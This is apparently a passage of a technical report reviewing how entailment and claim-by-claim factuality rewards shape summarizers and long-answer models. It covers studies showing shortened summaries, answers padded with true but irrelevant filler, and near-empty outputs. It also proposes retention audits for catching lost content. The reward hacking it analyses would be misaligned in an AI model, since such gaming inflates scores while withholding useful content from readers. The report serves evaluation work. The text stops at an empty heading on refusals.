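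Truncating a summary does not affect its conciseness score. The bridge summary that stops after the closure scores 1/1 on conciseness but 1/5 on completeness. Completeness has the opposite weakness, since a copy of the whole article would score 100%. Neither score measures accuracy, as *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) observes. A summary could include all the key facts and also mention a lorry that never existed, so developers need to read completeness alongside precision.

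FineSurE is also only modestly accurate on single summaries. On 2,500 news summaries, its completeness scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human scores when people supplied the key facts and 0.57 when GPT-4 extracted them. The correlations for rankings of whole summarization systems were much higher, at 0.95 and 0.91 respectively. Scores based on GPT-4's key facts therefore look good enough to show that a model is losing content on average, but they would make a noisy reward, since reinforcement learning depends on the scores of individual summaries. The evidence comes almost entirely from news, and Song, Su and colleagues expect that other fields, such as medicine, may need different prompts.

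People can also judge importance directly. For *UniSumEval* (2024), several language models proposed key facts, and human annotators kept those that were significant, correct and relevant to the source. This saves a lot of work, but the annotators never see a fact that no model proposed, and models may well overlook the same facts when proposing key facts as when writing summaries. Annotators need to know who will read the summary and why, because without instructions they may agree as little as the models did in Fox and colleagues' experiment. It is also safer to finish the ratings before anyone sees the trained model's output, because an omitted fact can look unimportant in hindsight.

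### Rules that reject thin answers

Some benchmarks deal with omission by setting a minimum standard. For example, FACTS Grounding (Jacovi et al.) counts a response that doesn't address the request as inaccurate, even if the source document supports every word.

The penalty for unhelpful answers matters as much as the test for detecting them. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study of legal research tools, measures groundedness only for correct or partly correct answers, which excludes refusals and unhelpful answers. Suppose a model gives 80 substantial answers to 100 questions, 72 of them grounded, and after training gives only 50, of which 48 are grounded. The grounded share of substantial answers rises from 90% to 96%. Under the FACTS rule, which divides by all 100 questions, the score falls from 72% to 48%. The legal study reports correctness separately, so its readers can see this kind of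 drop.

A minimum standard doesn't reward content beyond the minimum. If a summary passes with three of the five bridge facts, a model trained on that standard could shorten its answers until they barely pass. How strict the judge can be also depends on whether its prompt includes the document. Jacovi and colleagues tried prompts with only the user's request and prompts that added the document. A judge without the document can recognise a vague answer, but it can't detect that a specific answer left out the repair cost.

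The image questions in the later FACTS suite use a more explicit standard. Annotators list the facts relevant to each question and mark the essential ones, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Cheng and colleagues compared the automatic judge with people, setting the coverage threshold at half the essential facts. The judge passed 64% of the responses that people considered adequate and failed 83% of those they considered too thin. It tended to be too strict, which is better than being too lenient if the aim is to prevent thin answers, but as a training reward it would fail to reward about a third of the adequate ones.

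### A retention audit

A retention audit tracks individual claims from before training to after it. In an example constructed for this report, a model's summaries of a fixed set of articles contain 350 supported claims and 150 unsupported ones before training. Two different training runs, which for simplicity only delete claims, produce the following results.

| | Before training | Run A | Run B |
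|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 350 | 300 | 175 |
| Unsupported claims | 150 | 30 | 17 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Supported claims that survive | – | 86% | 50% |
| Unsupported claims removed | – | 80% | 89% |

Run B removed 13 more unsupported claims than run A but also lost 125 more supported ones, almost ten for each extra error it removed. Supported claims made up 29% of run A's deletions and 57% of run B's. The two runs would look equal if judged only on precision.

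A badly chosen K would hide the difference between the runs. If the claims come from 100 articles, the summaries average 3 supported claims in run A and 1.75 in run B. With K = 5, S/K is 0.60 for run A and 0.35 for run B. With K = 1, it is capped at 1 for both, provided every summary has at least one supported claim.

For the audit, the developer has the anchor model and the trained model summarize the same articles under the same settings. A checker that was not used in the reward then verifies the claims, because the trained model may have learned to exploit the original scorer's mistakes. For each supported claim in the anchor model's summary, a person or a separate model records whether the trained model's summary keeps it, weakens it or drops it. Recording weakened claims catches changes such as "five months" becoming "several months", which a count of supported claims would miss.

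The developer needs to match individual claims because training adds claims as well as removing them. A total of 300 supported claims could mean that 300 of the original 350 remain, or that 200 remain and the model added 100 new ones. The developer should count new supported claims separately, since the model may have replaced an unreliable detail with a useful one or with filler. Two samples from an untrained model will also differ, so the developer should have the anchor model summarize the articles twice and measure how many claims in the first set of summaries are missing from the second. Only losses beyond that level are evidence of an effect of training.

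Losing 50% of the claims in run B could still be harmless if the lost claims were trivial. Suppose annotators had marked 100 of the original 350 claims as important. If 95 of them survive, run B mostly dropped trivial claims, but if only 50 do, it dropped important claims at the same rate as unimportant ones. People should also read a sample of the removed claims that the checker had marked unsupported, because if the checker wrongly rejects true claims, removing them looks like an improvement.

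Retention measures only whether a trained model keeps the supported claims made by its earlier version, the anchor model. If the anchor model's summary never mentioned the bus diversion, the trained model can keep every supported claim and still omit the diversion. Measuring recall of key facts taken from the source instead of the old summary can detect this omission.

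## What happened when summarizers were trained on entailment

Roit and colleagues' 2023 paper is still the most detailed account of a summarizer trained on an entailment reward. They measured summary length, manually compared summaries from different stages of training, and had people rate the results, but they didn't run a retention audit. The summaries became shorter and lost some details, yet the raters found them more accurate, more concise and more likely to capture the main idea.

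### The reward and the training runs

Roit and colleagues used T5, a family of Google language models, in sizes of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. They first trained the models on human-written summaries, then used the results as both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the anchor model. The scorer was another 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on a public dataset of entailment problems.

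The reward for a summary is a weighted sum of two terms:

> reward = (1 − α) × log P(article entails summary) + α × Σ log(anchor model's probability / trained model's probability)

The first term is the entailment reward from the break-even calculations, which the model receives only at the end-of-text token. The second term sums over all the summary's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. On average, it lowers the reward whenever the trained model's probabilities differ from the anchor model's, and a larger α increases the penalty for a given difference.

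The KL penalty is also the only part of the reward that can discourage omission. The anchor model was trained to imitate human summaries, so it gives a very low probability to a summary that stops after three words. But it may give a summary that omits an event's date almost as high a probability as one that includes it, and then the penalty does little to discourage the omission.

Roit and colleagues compared two settings. The weak-KL setting had α = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1, and the strong-KL setting had α = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely words more often, so it tries out more varied summaries during training. Differences between the two settings therefore can't be put down to α alone. When the researchers varied α and temperature separately, a lower α and a higher temperature each raised the entailment score and moved the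 summaries further from the references. (The caption of one appendix table swaps the two settings, so anyone repeating the experiment should follow the main text.)

Most of the results come from XSum, the dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that Maynez and colleagues also studied. Roit and colleagues also trained models on TL;DR, a set of about 120,000 Reddit posts with short summaries, and tested those models on CNN/DM, a set of news articles with bullet-point highlights.

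### Shorter summaries and one collapse

The table gives the XSum results for the 11-billion-parameter model. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, and length is in tokens. The second row shows a simpler method, in which the researchers used the same scorer to remove unsupported reference summaries from the training data and did no reinforcement learning.

| Training | Summaries the scorer accepts | ROUGE-1 | Mean length |
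|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Supported references only | 74.5% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong KL | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak KL | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

Summaries became 7% shorter with strong KL regularization and 18% shorter with weak KL regularization. Roit and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the model learning to mention fewer details, which lowers the risk of an inconsistency. A question-based metric not used in training also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8 in the weak-KL setting, so the faithfulness gain did not come only from exploiting flaws in the scorer.

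The later gains in acceptance rate came with more shortening than the earlier ones. Going from the original model to the strong-KL model raised the acceptance rate by 19 points and removed 1.6 tokens per summary. Going from strong to weak KL raised it by another 11 points and removed another 2.4 tokens. You would expect this if training first corrects errors and then increasingly deletes doubtful details, although the difference in temperature may also have contributed.

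The fall in ROUGE-1 is weaker evidence of lost content than it looks, because most of XSum's reference summaries are unfaithful, and a model that stops inventing facts will share fewer words with them.

On the other two datasets, the acceptance rate had less room to rise, and training shortened the summaries less. The scorer already accepted 94.1% of the original model's TL;DR summaries. Weak-KL training raised this to 99.4% and reduced the average length from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. On CNN/DM, the rate rose from 92.5% to 95.0% and the average length fell from 30.1 to 28.2 tokens. An earlier model trained on human preferences wrote longer TL;DR summaries, averaging 37.1 tokens, and the scorer accepted 94.6% of them.

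In a comparison of model sizes on XSum, the 220-million-parameter model's summaries shrank to about half the length of the references, while the two larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues call this hacking the reward and suggest two explanations. A larger model may be better at satisfying both the entailment reward and the KL penalty at once. The anchor model is also the same size as the trained model, and a larger anchor may be better at giving low probabilities to uninformative summaries. They didn't test these explanations separately, which they could have done by training a small model with a large anchor.

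Model size may not fully explain the collapse. One 220-million-parameter model in the main results didn't collapse, and its summaries shortened from 20.5 to 17.7 tokens. According to a note, the researchers trained it at a temperature of 0.3 because of instability. But they also describe the collapse as happening in the strong-KL setting, which already used that temperature. It is therefore unclear which settings caused the collapse, and a developer working with a small model should watch output length whatever the value of α.

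### Which details disappeared

Roit and colleagues compared the strong-KL model's summaries of 200 articles at intervals of 4,000 training steps to find out what training had changed. They selected 60 cases where the scorer's label had changed between one version and the next, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a time or place, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader. In 16, it had changed the main claim, and in 8 it had swapped one detail for another, such as a different name. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

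In one case of omission, an early summary reported that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The later summary left out manslaughter and gave the boy's age as four. In one case of generalisation, the early summary said that two astronauts had "landed in Florida", while the later one said that they had "returned to Earth".

The break-even calculations predict these changes, but the analysis doesn't show how many of them did harm, because Roit and colleagues don't say whether the articles supported the details that disappeared. If the article about the water park never mentioned manslaughter, the model was right to drop it, but if it did, readers lost a true and important fact. The scorer had rejected most of the earlier versions, so many of the lost details were probably wrong.

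The sample also leaves out some deletions that the reward encourages. If removing a detail raises the entailment probability from 0.90 to 0.97, the reward increases but the verdict stays the same, so that deletion would not have been among the 60 cases. All the cases also come from the strong-KL model. The weak-KL model shortened its summaries more than twice as much, but nobody has published a similar analysis of what it removed.

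Human raters still found unsupported content in 39 of 100 summaries by the trained weak-KL model, and 28 of these contained small additions such as names, numbers, places or job titles. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The scorer had accepted most of these summaries, possibly because it relied on its own background knowledge. Training on this reward can therefore remove a true detail that gets a low score while keeping an invented one that the scorer accepts.

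### What the human raters judged

Eleven trained raters judged summaries of 100 XSum articles, with three raters for each summary. They answered four yes-or-no questions, with instructions to answer no for even a slight problem. The table gives the percentage of yes answers to three of the questions for the 11-billion-parameter models and the references.

| Summaries | Supported by the article | Captures the main idea | Concise |
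|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Strong KL | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Weak KL | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| BBC references | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

The model that shortened its summaries most also captured the main idea most often, which is the best evidence that an entailment reward does not simply produce empty summaries. The published margins of error, about five percentage points, treat all 300 ratings as independent, although each summary received three of them. If we count only 100 independent judgements, the margin for a difference between two models is about 13 points. The weak-KL model's 16-point gain on the main idea still exceeds that margin, but the strong-KL model's 9-point gain is less certain.

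The instructions to raters define a main idea as "a fact or theme that is central to the article's discussion" and ask only whether the summary captures it. These scores therefore don't measure how much else the summary includes. A summary of the bridge story that reported only the closure would probably pass. The instructions also allow a no when errors in key details obscure the main idea, so correcting errors can raise these scores even if the summary contains no more information.

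For conciseness, the raters had to answer no if a summary included any detail that wasn't central to the article. None of the four questions covered important omissions other than the main idea. Leaving out a detail could therefore help a summary pass and would rarely make it fail.

One-sentence summaries also limit what this experiment can show about omission. A news sentence needs a subject and a verb, which usually convey the main event, so the model can drop little beyond when, where or why it happened. A model trained the same way to write five-sentence summaries might omit whole facts, such as the bus diversion in the bridge story. The CNN/DM summaries were somewhat longer, but the raters didn't judge them.

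The ratings do give some evidence about truncation. The remaining question asked whether the summary was comprehensible, and the instructions listed partly cut-off text as a reason to answer no. The weak-KL model passed 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% before reinforcement learning, so it evidently wasn't breaking off mid-sentence. For the small model that collapsed, the researchers give only the average length, which doesn't show whether its summaries were complete.

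### Summarizers that became longer

Entailment training doesn't always shorten summaries. In *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of scorer as Roit and colleagues but a different training method. They had a mid-sized T5 model write several candidate summaries for each article and scored each one. They trained the model to give the higher-scoring summary in each pair a higher probability, while a KL term kept it close to its earlier version. Unlike Roit and colleagues, they generated the candidates only once, so the model never learned from summaries it wrote later in training.

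The table compares the model before and after this training on five test sets. The training did not include the length control that Zablotskaia and colleagues added in a separate version.

| Dataset | Summaries the scorer accepts | Mean length | Repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | 48.5% → 80.0% | 17.8 → 18.6 | 0.4% → 0.6% |
| CNN/DM (news) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 51.1 → 66.5 | 2.7% → 15.7% |
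| ForumSum (online forums) | 73.0% → 78.3% | 31.7 → 38.1 | 7.9% → 18.5% |
| SAMSum (chats) | 73.0% → 86.6% | 18.6 → 30.0 | 2.0% → 5.3% |
| RedditTIFU (personal stories) | 69.1% → 85.8% | 14.5 → 18.9 | 0.7% → 3.8% |

Summaries became longer on all five datasets. Zablotskaia and colleagues noticed that longer summaries tended to get slightly higher entailment scores, and they suspected that the model was exploiting this, because large increases in length often came from repeating the same sentences. If we estimate the amount of repetition by multiplying length by the share of repeated tokens, it seems to explain more than half of the growth on CNN/DM and ForumSum but only about a tenth on SAMSum, a chat dataset. The text added to the SAMSum summaries therefore seems to be mostly new wording, and people rated their overall quality at 3.94 out of 5, up from 3.41. On ForumSum, the quality rating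 hardly changed (3.46 to 3.44), and the share of summaries that people judged factual fell from 92% to 89%.

An ideal scorer never rewards an extra claim, so the link between length and score must come from the scorer's quirks or from other differences between the candidates. For example, longer candidates may copy more from the source. Before training, a developer can sample several summaries of each article and check whether the longer ones score higher. If they do, the model may learn to pad its summaries instead of shortening them.

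Longer summaries can still be vaguer, so a check on length alone can miss lost detail. In one example from XSum, an article reports that a teenager died after a stabbing and that police arrested a 15-year-old boy on suspicion of murder. Before entailment training, the model wrote a 13-word summary stating that a 16-year-old had died after a stabbing in Leeds. The BBC's own summary confirms the age and the city, but neither was in the article text given to the model. After training, the model wrote a 20-word summary that reported the arrest of a "teenage boy" and placed the stabbing in West Yorkshire. The article fully supported this summary, but it left out the victim's age, the city, and the arrested boy's age, which the article did state.

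Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, also trained summarizers to rank candidates. One of their scorers, DAE, checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary, then gives the summary the score of its least supported link. If the other links keep their scores, adding a phrase can't raise the summary's score, but deleting the weakest phrase often will. Whole-summary entailment creates the same incentive.

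On CNN/DM, an expert judged 99% of the DAE-trained model's summaries factual, compared with 76% for a model trained the same way on ROUGE. On XSum, the figures were 50% and 38%. Relevance fell slightly on CNN/DM, from 4.17 to 4.04 out of 5, and rose from 3.25 to 3.29 on XSum. However, relevance measured how far a summary contained only important information, so a summary could score well while leaving much of that information out. Chern and colleagues didn't report lengths, so it's unclear whether the models became more accurate partly by writing less.

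### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 experiment with a modern summarizer trained on an entailment score alone. Recent work tends to combine scorers or mark individual errors instead. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) argue that a single metric can make reinforcement learning unstable, citing Roit and colleagues. They generate two similarly worded summaries of each document, score both with an entailment metric (SummaC-Conv) and a similarity metric, and keep only the pairs that both metrics rank the same way. They then train models to prefer the higher-scoring summary in each pair.

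This may give models less reason to shorten their summaries, because two similarly worded summaries will usually differ little in length. Requiring a second metric to agree could also help with SummaC-Conv's weaknesses, since Ramprasad and Wallace fooled it, among other scorers, with empty phrases. Ye and colleagues report better factuality across several models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek. But their main metrics measure factuality, coherence and overlap with references, and none directly counts the important facts that a summary leaves out.

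Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words in summaries and trained models to make those words less likely. The paper's opening example shows the same trade-off, although the training didn't use an entailment reward. In a chat, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons because she has to shop, cook and clean, and Robert asks her to text him the address. The baseline summary included Pam's reasons but wrongly said that Robert would provide the address. Two of the three training methods produced summaries that corrected the mistake but left out her reasons. One example can't show how often this happens, and the main results measure only faithfulness.

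The clearest recent evidence of lost content comes from a related task, answering questions from retrieved passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for the share of its sentences that the passages support. The scorer checks support much as an entailment model does, but it judges each sentence separately. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Exact match with the expected short answers, a separate measure of correct content, fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

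Copying explains much of the rise in reward. Before training, sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied from the passages. Training raised the share of copied text from 38.8% to 72.8%. When the reward is an average over sentences, a short, mostly copied answer is a safe way to score well, for the same reason that mean precision favours keeping only the most reliable claim.

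Pham and colleagues also tried preference training, in which the model learned from pairs of answers to prefer the better-supported one. Answers still shrank, to 56 words. Zablotskaia and colleagues used a similar method and their summaries became longer, so training on ranked pairs probably doesn't by itself determine whether outputs get shorter or longer. The scorer, the task and the choice of candidates may all matter.

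The shrinking also depended on the exact reward. Pham and colleagues designed an alternative that scores each sentence separately and gives no credit to sentences that are copied or merely restate the question. Across four models and five datasets, training with this reward increased the number of supported sentences that models wrote in their own words by a median of 46%, and avoided the large drop in length. These results come from a recent preprint, and the gains would need testing on summarization, where a good summary may copy some wording from its source.

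None of these studies documents truncation in a summarizer. The 14-word answers on ASQA come closest, since they are far too short for questions that need several facts, but Pham and colleagues don't report whether the answers break off or contain one finished sentence. A developer can check for cut-off text and early stopping by recording how many outputs lack final punctuation and how many key facts they include from the second half of each source. If more outputs lack final punctuation, the text is probably breaking off, while a loss of later facts with normal punctuation suggests that the model has learned to stop early.

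## What happened with claim-by-claim rewards on long answers

A request such as "Tell me a bio of Mindy Smith" gives a model more freedom than a one-sentence summary does. The model can raise its precision by leaving out doubtful facts, but it can also add safe facts about something else or decline to answer. Experiments since 2024 have produced all three behaviors. Most of these experiments test factuality in answers written from memory, but their rewards use the same counts as a claim-by-claim faithfulness reward. The results therefore also matter for summarizers, although a summarizer has its source at hand and less reason to refuse.

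### How a long answer gets its score

Many of these experiments use VeriScore, a scorer developed by Song and colleagues. A language model extracts the verifiable claims, using the surrounding sentences for context. VeriScore then searches Google for evidence on each claim and counts the claims that the evidence supports.

The original program takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by processing the claims in parallel, with 32 GPUs reserved for scoring.

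VeriScore doesn't check whether a claim answers the question, so a model trained on it can earn reward with filler claims. According to Amatya and colleagues, an earlier scorer called SAFE did check this, but Song and colleagues objected that its check also threw out many verifiable claims.

The counts are also noisy. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers produced the same list of claims both times. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A model trained on these verdicts will therefore lose reward for some true claims, probably most often for obscure ones.

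### Early results from preference training

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 70B on pairs of its own answers. For questions that call for facts, they measured the precision of several answers and trained the model to prefer the most precise to the least precise. For comparison, they trained other versions on pairs ranked by helpfulness or on both kinds of pair together.

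Training on precision alone made biographies about 5% shorter. The average biography lost 1.3 correct facts (from 21.1 to 19.8) and 2.9 false ones (from 26.8 to 23.9). But on the other three sets of prompts, it made answers 21% to 29% longer. Lin and colleagues attribute the general growth in length to the helpfulness reward, but this version used that reward only to discard pairs that differed too much in helpfulness.

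The longer answers often contained fewer facts. On Alpaca Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions, length rose by 23% while the number of facts, counting both correct and false ones, fell from 45.7 to 36.5. The precision reward may not be the only cause, because training on helpfulness also made answers less dense with facts, increasing their length by 64% but the number of facts by only 26%.

On general instructions, judges also preferred the helpfulness-trained model to the precision-trained model, which won 40.8% of their comparisons. The version trained on both kinds of pair won 51.7% against the helpfulness-trained model.

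### A reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues wanted to stop models from gaming precision during reinforcement learning, so they also rewarded detail and relevance. Their reward for an answer is:

> S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's, otherwise 0)

The first two terms are the smoothed precision and the detail bonus from the break-even calculations. The judge in the third term is the base model, which writes its own answer and then picks the better of the two. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

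The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, reasoning before each answer, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise of the ten. In the second, it wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 other questions and learned from the reward. They also tried preference training as the second stage, using pairs of answers similar in length.

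They tested the models on six benchmarks. LongFact consists of requests for several paragraphs about an object or concept, and Biography consists of requests for accounts of people's lives. FAVA and AlpacaFact contain a wider mix of fact-seeking requests, while FactBench-Hard and Factory-Hard contain prompts chosen for their difficulty. The table gives averages over all six. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

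| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| RL on precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| RL on precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| RL on precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
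| RL on all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| RL on all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Fine-tuning raised precision by 10.9 points but cut detail from 23.5 to 17.5 supported claims. Choosing the most precise of ten samples would be expected to reduce detail, because answers with fewer false statements tend to be shorter. The switch to reasoning before answering, prompted with two hand-written examples, may also have contributed. GPT-4o still preferred the fine-tuned model's answers about half the time, so losing a quarter of the supported claims apparently didn't put them at a disadvantage overall.

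By contrast, reinforcement learning on precision alone increased detail. Compared with the base model, supported claims rose to 30.0 and unsupported claims fell by more than half. Despite these better counts, GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small bonus for detail raised precision and detail further but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The researchers found that the answers contained general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

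The main alternative to brevity is for the model to keep its doubtful claims and dilute them with these safe filler claims. In an early run, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate to 54.4% and barely changed precision or detail. The researchers chose this version, which has no detail bonus, as their main model. Its win rate ranged from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on Factory-Hard. On Factory-Hard, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2, the largest relative increase on any benchmark, yet GPT-4o slightly preferred the base model. Some of the extra claims may still have been filler.

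A published pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York shows several of these changes. The base model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left both out and gave the hospital's street address, which the base model had omitted. It also added padding, such as a remark that the hospital, like many others, played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic.

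A large detail bonus can outweigh the relevance term. With λ = 0.1, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward. The win rate fell by 8.7 points over the same range, which would lower the reward by only 0.009 at μ = 0.1 if the training judge agreed with GPT-4o. Unsupported claims also rose, from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer.

The effect of the smaller detail bonus is harder to explain. With λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which seems too little to cause such a large change. The researchers give one result per setting, so some of the differences between rows may be due to chance. They also had no human ratings, and automatic judges scored both precision and win rate.

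### Why precision alone didn't shorten the answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues write that optimizing for factuality alone led their model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Their ablation seems to contradict this, because the model trained on precision alone made more supported claims than the base model. Total claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 because unsupported claims fell by more than supported claims rose. If this run started from the fine-tuned model, as the main one did, supported claims rose from 17.5 to 30.0 during reinforcement learning.

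The smoothed formula may explain part of this, because it gives very short answers a low score. But it offers little reward for making a long answer longer. At a precision of 70%, going from twenty claims to forty adds only 0.016 to the score, about as much as raising precision by 1.7 points.

Filler probably explains more of the growth. Suppose an answer has 17 supported claims out of 30, for a reward of 0.55. Adding ten general statements, each with a 95% chance of support, raises the expected reward to 0.65. Deleting ten false claims instead would raise it to 0.81, but the model would have to know which ones were false. Safe general statements are easier to find, and adding them also raises plain precision, as long as they are more likely to be supported than the rest of the answer.

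Smoothing also rewards filler even after the doubtful claims are gone. An answer containing only statements with a 99% chance of support has an expected precision of 0.99 at any length, but its smoothed precision rises from 0.90 with ten statements to 0.97 with forty.

The training method may also matter. Fine-tuning and preference training use a fixed set of answers, in which the precise ones tend to be short. Reinforcement learning lets the model try new kinds of answer, including ones padded with safe facts. The shortening that the researchers describe may come from the fine-tuning stage or from earlier runs. Their ablation doesn't include a run on plain S/T with everything else unchanged, which would show how much smoothing contributes.

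### The same scorer and an all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also trained a model, Qwen3-8B, with VeriScore as the reward, and it too learned to write filler. The share of unsupported claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares models' answers to general requests, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The researchers found that a model could exploit the reward with irrelevant facts or broad, trivially true statements. Their description of the reward covers only the extraction and checking of claims, so the study probably didn't test the relevance term.

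Their own proposal gives an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Every extra claim is therefore another chance to lose the whole reward. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. The AlpacaEval score stayed close to its original level, at 53.9.

One reason may be that the checker penalizes only contradictions. It doesn't penalize a true but obscure fact that the documents don't mention, while VeriScore would count that fact as unsupported. However, the checker also doesn't penalize invented facts that the documents don't address. A retention audit would be needed to show whether the model kept its original correct claims or replaced some of them with easier ones.

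The result also depended on the KL penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the same reward led to overly short, uninformative answers when the penalty was weaker. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward with a similar all-or-nothing term for claims, but its training method drops the KL penalty, so only the other parts of the reward can discourage short answers.

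### Five methods on a common test

Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five methods, first in setups close to the originals and then on a single base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The methods included FLAME, the three-term reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (which they call FactGRPO), and Huang and Chen's FactAlign. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable and trains on those labels.

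The other two methods train on questions with short answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct answers and refusals, and also checks the facts in the model's reasoning. *FAITH* (2026) adds to each question an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

None of the methods fully reproduced its published results. The table shows results from the common test on 490 biographies, before and after a language model filtered out claims irrelevant to the request.

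| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it outputs almost nothing. The only other significant gain on long answers came from FactGRPO, whose F1@20 on biographies after filtering was 0.017 higher than the base model's. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers recalculated K from a larger pool of models.

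Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. That figure alone doesn't show that the reward caused them, because the other methods that wrote long answers had shares of up to 46%, and none had a lower share than FactGRPO. Better evidence is that the reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. That answer had a smoothed precision of 0.93, while a bare refusal would have received no reward because it makes no claims.

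The relevance term is too small to correct this. At μ = 0.1, a focused answer with a typical precision of 0.35 gets a reward of at most 0.45 even when the judge prefers it, less than half the reward for the answer about garden designers. Amatya and colleagues accidentally left the term out of the run that produced the example. When they repeated the training with it, the results barely changed.

Relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for all the models that wrote long answers. The true drops are probably smaller, because where the two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The drops give no consistent sign that FactGRPO added filler. Filtering lowered FactGRPO's precision less than the base model's on biographies (4.1 points against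 6.8) but more on Alpaca-Fact (15.3 against 12.7).

Amatya and colleagues tested FactGRPO with only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly rose, so the model had barely begun to learn from it. Supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 10.3 during fine-tuning and then to 10.1 during reinforcement learning. The first drop resembles the loss of detail that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw after fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning was too short to show whether full training would have reversed that drop.

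The comparison also used one run per method, one 8-billion-parameter model and only English data. Some of the original materials were missing, which alone can prevent a method's results from being reproduced. For example, FLAME retrained with substitute reward models kept its factuality advantage at 70 billion parameters but won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, versus 51.2% in the published results.

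FactAlign shows how much the training materials can matter. The released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims than its base model and 6% more supported ones. A smaller version that Amatya and colleagues trained without part of the original data scored worse than it had before training. Its answers shrank from 705 to 593 words, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0 and repeated sentences became less common. The shorter answers therefore didn't contain fewer claims, but unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

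### Collapse into refusals

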